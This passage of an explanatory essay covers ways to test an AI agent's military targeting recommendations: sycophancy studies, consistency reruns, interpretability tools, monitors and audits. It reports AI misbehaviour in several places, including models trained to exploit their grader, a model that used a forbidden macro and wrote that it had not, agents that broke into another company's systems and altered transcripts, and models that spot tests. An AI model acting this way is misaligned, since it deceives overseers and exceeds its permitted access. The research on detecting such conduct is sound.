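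Current models are less likely to give in to a user's mistaken objection, but they vary a lot. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models correct solutions to engineering problems and a student's claim that the work was wrong. Commercial models rejected the correct solution 12.4% of the time on problems they had solved themselves. Gemini 4 Argon did so in 1.6% of cases and the older Gemini 3.1 Pro in 25.5%. In longer conversations, eight models failed the test of excessive agreement in *FIGS* (2026) between 26% and 64% of the time. An instruction to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's failures from 27% to 3%, but made most models' replies more paternalistic.

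The way an analyst words a doubt can also affect the model's answer. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked eleven commercial models moral questions, then compared their second answers with and without a line of pressure from the user. GPT-5 Mini reversed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user made a mild challenge without giving an opinion. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 points with an opposing opinion and 22 with a mild challenge. The effect of an opposing opinion was about 40 points larger on borderline questions than on those where the model always gave the same answer. Borderline buildings are also the ones an analyst is most likely to ask about. The safest approach is to ask for evidence on both sides without giving an opinion.

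A challenge can also lead a model to correct itself. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) told small open-weight models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and compared short and long replies. One model, Qwen3-4B, initially answered 66% of the questions correctly. When allowed several hundred words to reply, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, so its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. When limited to 96 tokens (word fragments), it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy did not improve.

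If a is the share of answers that were right at first, c the share of wrong answers the model corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

and the challenge helps only if a is below c/(c + k). For Qwen3-4B this break-even point is 76%. An agent that was right about 190 of 200 buildings and reacted the same way would fall from 95% to about 84%. If it abandoned just 1.6% of its right answers, as Gemini 4 Argon did with the engineering problems, it would gain less than a point. Routinely challenging a good agent therefore does little good and may do harm.

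*Not One Belief* (2026) found no benefit from challenging models on short factual questions, because they dropped right answers and didn't correct wrong ones. Lee's result may differ because a model can reason its way to a better answer on some exam questions but can't supply a fact it lacks, such as the contents of the warehouse. If the agent withdraws its recommendation after the analyst expresses doubt, the analyst should ask which document changed its answer, since a reversal that isn't based on a document is no evidence about the building.

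### Running the agent again without the decisive fact

A better test is to change the fact the agent called decisive, run the agent again in a fresh session, and see whether the recommendation changes. The session must be fresh because an earlier answer influences later ones. Huang and Zhang found that models tended to stay with an answer already in the conversation even when nobody pressured them.

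Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define this kind of consistency for reasoning traces, but their definition works equally well for an answer to an operator's question. Let x₁ be the material the agent had, y₁ its recommendation and e its explanation. Let x₂ be the same material with the decisive fact changed, and y₂ the recommendation from the new run. In slightly simplified notation, the score is

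φ(x₁, e, y₁, x₂, y₂) = 1[y₁ and y₂ both match what e implies] − 1

The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. A consistent explanation therefore scores 0, and an inconsistent one scores −1. The tester repeats the new run several times and averages the scores.

To be testable, the explanation has to imply something definite. "The imagery report was one of several indicators" fits any result, so the analyst should first ask, "Would you still propose this building without the imagery report?" Suppose the agent answers no. The software then runs the original request 20 times with the report hidden and 20 times with it included. The table gives two possible results.

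| | Proposed with the report | Proposed without it | Average φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation holds | 17 of 20 | 1 of 20 | −0.05 |
| Explanation fails | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 | −0.80 |

In the first case, the agent described its behavior correctly, and the analyst learns that the recommendation depends on a three-year-old description. The next step is to get a new photograph. In the second case, something else is producing the recommendation. The analyst could hide the truck log next, then the old strike reports that mention the district. The comparison runs are necessary because an agent that proposed the building in only two of 20 runs with the report would rarely propose it without the report either.

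In the 2026 study by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The first explanation sounded reasonable, and only the second run showed that the model did not apply its stated principle consistently.

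The test can mislead in several ways. Hiding one report doesn't remove the description of the earth banks if another document repeats it. The search tool may replace the hidden report with a passage the agent had not seen, which changes two things at once. And if either the earth banks or the trucks would be enough for the agent to reach its conclusion, hiding only one changes nothing even though both mattered, so the tester also has to hide them together. Even a perfect score doesn't show whether the building contains ammunition.

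With enough computing power, the 40 runs can take place at the same time, so the analyst might wait only as long as for one. Five runs of each kind would usually reveal a difference as large as 17 to 1. Vendors could give each citation a button that hides the source and repeats the request. Testers who instead alter a report, for instance by giving it last week's date to see whether its age matters, must work on a separate copy of the archive so that nobody later finds the false version and believes it.

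Developers could also train models to pass consistency tests. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its description of its behavior matches what it does in a separate context. Pres and colleagues support such training but warn that a model may satisfy a consistency measure by becoming overly cautious. An agent trained this way might also learn to give reasons so vague that nothing it did could contradict them.

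### A second model arguing the opposite case

A headquarters can give the same documents to a second model and instruct it to argue that the building is civilian, instead of asking the agent what counts against its own recommendation. The second model has no earlier answer to justify. If one of the eight uncited passages is a business record showing that a food wholesaler rents the warehouse, the second model is likely to mention that record.

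Reading a 250-word objection and opening two more sources would take about five minutes per case, which adds about 83 hours of staff time for 1,000 cases. The main weakness is that the second model will produce an argument even when the building is full of shells. An objection is therefore not evidence in itself, and the analyst has to look in it for new facts that can be checked.

When a second agent objects to the first agent's answer, the first is a poor judge of the objection. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had models write arguments for wrong answers to exam questions, then showed these to models that had answered correctly. The seven models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their right answers, with GPT-5.1 at 23.4%. When the arguments came from a different model, which model was being challenged explained 77% of the variation in these rates, while which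 model wrote the arguments explained only 12%. So if a vendor lets two agents resolve a disagreement between themselves, the result may depend mostly on how easily the first one changes its answer.

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), a language model's counterarguments led some people to reverse their judgments in moral dilemmas that had no correct answer, most often when they had little confidence or found the question hard. A second model could therefore lead a hesitant analyst to reject a sound recommendation as well as a bad one. Neither model can help if both rely on the same outdated archive.

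### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes "evaluative AI", in which the person chooses a hypothesis and the software lists the evidence for and against it, without recommending an answer. The software may also rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones. The analyst might examine "ammunition store", "food depot" and "empty" in turn, and would see the same trucks listed under the first two.

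*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested a version that gives each piece of evidence a weight. In the simplest form, the weight is the logarithm of how much more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other:

weight = log₁₀(P(evidence if ammunition store) / P(evidence if ordinary warehouse))

We assumed earlier that trucks stop at night at 90% of ammunition stores and 80% of ordinary warehouses, which gives the trucks a weight of 0.05. If earth banks surround 60% of stores and 5% of warehouses, the banks have a weight of 1.08. An analyst who starts from even odds and treats the two signs as independent should put the probability of an ammunition store at 93%. With the trucks alone, it would be only 53%. If a new photograph showed that the banks were gone, the probability would fall to 32%, because their absence is evidence of an ordinary warehouse. If the weights were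 displayed, the analyst would see at once that nearly the whole case depends on the old report, which the analyst can't tell from the four-sentence rationale.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports two experiments in which people who used this approach made more accurate decisions and followed wrong advice less often than people who received a recommendation with an explanation. They took no longer to decide, but were slightly more likely to reject correct advice. A scripted conversation about people's own reasons, which He and colleagues based partly on Miller's idea, did no better than the ordinary conversation. Because it still gave people the AI's recommendation, it didn't test the most important part of Miller's proposal.

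The weights require data that a targeting cell may not have. A language model asked how many warehouses near a front line have earth banks might produce a plausible figure without data to support it. Participants in the 2024 experiments also paid more attention to the displayed evidence than to their own background knowledge, which is a drawback if the analyst knows about the wholesaler.

The approach also saves less work than a ranked list, because someone has to consider each building. With 1,000 buildings and 20 seconds for each, an analyst would probably glance at which column of evidence was longer and treat that as a recommendation. The approach suits planned targets better, because analysts have time to go through several hypotheses. Even then, an analyst who never considers that a building might be a clinic may never see the evidence for it, so the software should always include civilian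 uses among the options.

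## Whether interpretability tools could replace the model's own account

When an analyst questions the agent, the reply is more text from the same model. An interpretability tool instead reads the model's internal activity. As a model processes each word fragment, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in dozens of successive layers. These numbers contain information the model has extracted from the text so far, and its next word depends on them. If a tool could turn them into an accurate account of why the agent proposed the warehouse, nobody would need to rely on the four-sentence rationale.

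### Probes for a single concept

The simplest tool is a probe, which takes in an activation and puts out a score for one concept that researchers chose in advance. Most probes multiply each number in the activation by a weight and add up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The h's are the numbers that make up the activation. Researchers find the w's and b by training the probe on labeled examples, then test it on examples not used in training.

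For the warehouse, a developer could record the model's activity while it reads old and recent reports, train a probe to tell the two apart, and run the probe on the model's activity at the words "surrounded by earth banks". A high score would suggest that the activity contained information about the report's age, even though the rationale omits it, but would not show that the age affected the recommendation. The probe might also have learned some other difference, such as the layout of older reports, so the test examples should include old reports in the new layout. A low score would be harder to interpret, because the model may encode the age in a form that the probe's weighted sum misses.

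Probes take little extra compute to run because the model already computes the activations they read. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect, in real time, when an agent is earning a high score without doing its task properly. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent tests of its results would be useful.

### Features and neurons

A probe finds only what someone thought to look for, while a sparse autoencoder can find concepts that no one specified in advance. It is a second network that breaks an activation down into a few items, called features, from a large dictionary it has learned. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. For the word "ammunition" in the rationale, the autoencoder might return features labelled "military storage", "trucks" and "intelligence report", each with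 a strength. To check a label, researchers suppress the feature and see whether the model's output changes as they would expect from the label.

The dictionary may lack the concept that matters. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes, one of the model's odd habits, but none for the exploitation that explained those habits. The warehouse analyst might likewise find a feature for "earth banks" but none for outdated imagery.

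Some researchers now argue that the dictionary is unnecessary because the model's own neurons are readable. A neuron is a unit in the network that outputs one number, and for years most researchers thought that each one mixed unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job if their positive and negative values are counted separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand 2% to 4%. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata calls the new audits preliminary and says the percentage depends on what counts as one job.

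*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested written descriptions of neurons. Given only a description, a model could distinguish passages the neuron responds to from random text with 95% accuracy. This is fairly easy, since random text seldom resembles what a neuron responds to. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted values that a model had guessed from the description. For strong responses, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

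Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also examines individual neurons, covering both what activates them and what they add to the output. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron added "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates that neuron didn't mention the name, so a reasonable label can still leave out a neuron's effect.

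A model can still be unreadable when its individual neurons are readable, because so many are active at once. Tigges and colleagues could switch off about 92% of the neurons in the parts of the model they tested with little loss, but that leaves 320 per layer for each word fragment. The warehouse rationale has about 60 fragments, so an analyst would face some 19,000 active neurons in every layer, before counting the documents the agent read. Bigger models need more neurons per fragment. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models and found that the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about 20 times as many as the smallest.

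### Tracing influence from input to output

An attribution graph comes closest to showing what produced a recommendation. Each graph covers one text and one word of the model's output. It is a diagram of features or neurons, joined by arrows whose thickness shows how strongly each influenced the next. A graph for the word "ammunition" might have thick arrows from the earth banks and thin ones from the trucks. If the thickest arrow came from the district's name, the rationale would be unfaithful. Researchers check a graph by changing one of its features or neurons and seeing whether the output changes as the arrows indicate.

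Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a graph of Claude Opus 4.6's internal computation to explain why it had ignored a tool's result. They asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The graph showed that the model had computed an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, and that this outweighed the tool's result. An officer who read only the reply would have assumed that the number came from the tool.

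Arithmetic problems are short, however. Anthropic reported in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (March 2025) that such analysis took a few hours of human work for a prompt of only tens of words. Automation should have reduced that time. Arora, Wu and colleagues built a pipeline that traces such influences through neurons without first training a dictionary, which they describe in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). But the warehouse agent had eleven passages and several pages of notes in its text, and a graph of all that might be harder to read than the passages themselves.

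### Translating activity into text

The newest interpretability tools give their output in words. A lens lists words for the concepts an activation represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report as a preliminary result that an improved lens more reliably shows intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. An activation oracle goes further by answering questions. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes its input as activations from the model under study combined with a question in ordinary language, such as "Does the model treat this report as current?"

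Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their oracles also invented answers confidently, and that simply rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by ten percentage points. A question hints at what a plausible answer would be, so asking an oracle has the same weakness as asking the agent.

Their own method, the natural language autoencoder, takes no question. It consists of two modified copies of the model. The first turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The measure is the fraction of variance explained:

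FVE = 1 − (squared error of the rebuilt activation / squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect copy scores 1, and a copy no better than the average scores 0. The pairs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A high score doesn't establish that the text is true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for other evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyming couplet, the text mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", although the method worked only about half the time. This is decent evidence that the text captured something the model was using.

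However, many of the details are wrong. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of the Opus 4.6 version's claims about the input's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of its claims naming a person or thing and 24% of its claims giving a specific detail. In the warehouse case, the theme is ammunition storage, which is already on the analyst's screen. The analyst needs the age of the imagery report, which is a specific detail. If these rates carried over, the translation would be wrong most often about details of this kind.

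*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also reports an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Before the main training, the first copy trains on descriptions written by Claude. The experimenters trained one pair on normal descriptions and another on descriptions they had told Claude to make false.

| Practice descriptions | FVE after practice | Final FVE | Plausible claims after practice | Final plausible claims |
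|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second pair rebuilt activations almost as well as the first, though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. A few correct words, such as the last word of the passage, may have been enough to rebuild them. The model was small and its training data limited, and Anthropic's larger version is far more accurate. But a vendor that quoted only a reconstruction score would give a defense ministry almost no evidence that the translations were true.

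*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the source text from an activation, then has a separate model answer questions from the rebuilt text. A person can inspect that text, which makes some fabrications easier to catch.

### What developers now use the tools for

Interpretability researchers have become less ambitious about full explanation and more interested in practical uses. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they were turning away from reverse-engineering whole models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team now favors research likely to help safety work within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already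 runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

Lindsey also argues for continuing to develop tools that read a model's internal activity, because even imperfect ones become more valuable as models write down less of their reasoning.

### Putting a tool on the operator's screen

Even a perfect interpretability tool would explain only why the agent proposed the warehouse, so the analyst would still need a new photograph to find out what is in it.

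The first practical obstacle is access to the model's activations. A customer who rents a closed model normally receives only its text, so the vendor would have to run the tools or hand over the activations. An armed force that ran an open-weight model on its own classified network could run the tools itself if it had cleared staff who knew how.

Even investigators can lack access to the model they are studying. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts but could not query the main model involved. The investigators found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The alterations are a good argument for reading a model's internal activity as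 well as its text, and the investigators' limited access shows why a defense ministry should write access into the contract before it needs it.

Each new model also needs its own tools, or at least a check that the old ones still work. The main training of an autoencoder for a 27-billion-parameter open model took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. A defense ministry can afford that, but checking the result takes longer, and the Pentagon wants leading models in use within 30 days of release.

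Then someone has to read the output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that features and graphs need trained researchers to interpret them. The autoencoder's translations don't, but it writes about 500 word fragments for every activation, and running it on a whole text becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 fragments. Translating only 50 points in the warehouse agent's text would produce nearly 19,000 words, which would take about 78 minutes to read, while a full check of the rationale and its three sources takes seven minutes. Another model could summarize the translations for the analyst, but either the translations or the summary could be wrong.

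The most serious objection is that people might trust a translation too much. Marusich and colleagues found that fluent rationales increased reliance without improving accuracy, and a translation is also fluent text written by a language model. Analysts would give it more weight if the screen presented it as the agent's real reasoning. A translation that wrongly described the earth banks as recent could persuade an analyst who would have doubted the agent's rationale. Before anyone uses translations in a targeting cell, a trial should show them, including some wrong ones, to one group of military operators.

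### Inspecting a model before it enters service

Specialists who examine a model for weeks have few of these problems, because they can read at length, compare tools and discard fabricated claims. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. Translations of the model's internal activity showed that it represented the user as a native speaker of the other language long before it replied. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. Investigators would have struggled to think of the right question to ask an oracle, let alone the model.

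Finding something that a developer has hidden is much harder. Anthropic tested this on the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the hidden motive. An AI auditor that had the autoencoder but not the training data identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for auditors without the autoencoder. A ministry could repeat the audit. If each of 20 attempts had an independent 12% chance of success, there would be a 92% chance that at least one succeeded. But the ministry would also receive 17 or 18 wrong reports on average and, unlike Anthropic, would not know which reports were right.

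A test may also fail to represent real use because the model detects that it is a test. Anthropic's translations contained signs of this for 26% of the problems in a popular programming set, but for less than 1% of ordinary conversations whose users had opted in to training. If an agent behaved more carefully whenever a scenario resembled an exercise, its record on a training range would overstate how carefully it behaves in real use. Evaluators could use the tool to find scenarios that look artificial and rewrite them.

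Interpretability tools can also help find out what a contractor changed in a model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of further-trained models with those of the originals, and found that this helped an auditor discover hidden behaviors. IARPA, the research agency for American intelligence agencies, started its TrojAI program in 2019 to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular input triggers. Translation into text may be the wrong tool for detecting backdoors, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model may be unable to put its trigger into words even when other methods can detect it.

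An interpretability inspection that finds no sign of misalignment is weak evidence that a model is safe. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned but adds that "failure to do so tells us little".

### Alarms that send a recommendation for review

Probes are fast enough to run on every recommendation, and the operator doesn't need to understand them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for the company's own agents in which probes come first, then a model that reviews the case, then further automated investigation and a human response.

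A targeting cell could use the same arrangement to decide which recommendations get the 30-minute check. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a probe flags 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. The probe would flag 125 recommendations, including 30 of the 50 wrong ones.

| | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 95 | 24% |
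| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |

Checking the 125 flagged cases would take about 63 hours of staff time instead of 500, and reviewers would find a wrong recommendation in about one in four. Another 20 wrong recommendations would go unflagged, and operators might approve them more readily for that reason.

The alarm can respond only to what the model's activity contains. It might catch an agent that registered a report's age and left it out, or one that guessed when a search found nothing. It would not catch an error in an official record that the agent had no reason to doubt, as reportedly happened with the school in Minab. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and researchers don't understand their limits well, so a headquarters would have to measure these rates on its own cases. The vendor should not train the agent to avoid setting off the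 alarm, since the agent could learn to hide the signal without changing its behavior, much as Google's accidental penalty reduced mentions of shortcuts but not their use.

### Comparing a rationale with the activity behind it

In one training task, Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview not to use macros, which are small stored programs. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script saying it had not. Translations of its internal activity described an attempt to mislead whoever graded the task, which its written reasoning did not mention. Comparing a model's text with its internal activity can therefore expose a false statement, at least when specialists examine the case.

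Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using translations to generate hypotheses, then testing those with other methods. This would work for the warehouse. Suppose translations at several points mention the district's history of strikes, while the rationale mentions only banks, trucks and an intercept. Claims that recur across several points are more likely to be true, but a specialist can test this one by rerunning the agent with the old strike reports hidden. Nobody should trust the translation without the reruns, though the specialist might not have thought to hide those reports without it.

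This is too slow for a fleeting target and too laborious for 1,000 planned ones. A small team could do it for a sample of recommendations each week, and for any type of target on which the agent had recently been wrong. The team could then tell operators what to watch for.

### Models simple enough to read

All these tools are meant to explain a model that nobody designed to be readable. Cynthia Rudin has long argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can read directly. DARPA's Explainable AI program, which ran from 2017 to 2021, funded work on such models and on ways to explain opaque ones.

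Developers can make a language model somewhat more readable by changing its design. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* summarizes an early attempt, in which a different formula for neurons raised the share that a person could quickly interpret from 35% to 60%. The change may have worked partly by making other features harder to find. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the design of an older image-recognition model made at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none. But even a model with readable neurons has far too many for an operator to follow.

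An officer can read an entire scorecard. The weights of evidence from the previous section already form one, with 1.08 for earth banks and 0.05 for night-time trucks, which gave a 93% probability of an ammunition store from even odds. The designers could add a rule that halves the weight of any observation more than a year old. The banks, seen in three-year-old imagery, would then count for 0.54, and the probability would fall to 80%. This explanation is faithful because adding these weights is how the scorecard calculates the probability. An officer who thinks imagery that old deserves even less weight can say so and see how the probability changes.

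However, the scorecard needs a line for everything that matters. If its designers never thought of rental records, it will leave out the one that names a food wholesaler, though a language model might take that record into account. Someone also has to read the reports and fill in the scorecard.

In a combined system, the language model would search the archive and fill in the scorecard, with a source and date for each line, and the fixed formula would weigh the lines. The model could still misread a report or miss one, but the analyst would see "earth banks, three years old, weight 0.54" instead of a sentence in the present tense, and could check that line first.
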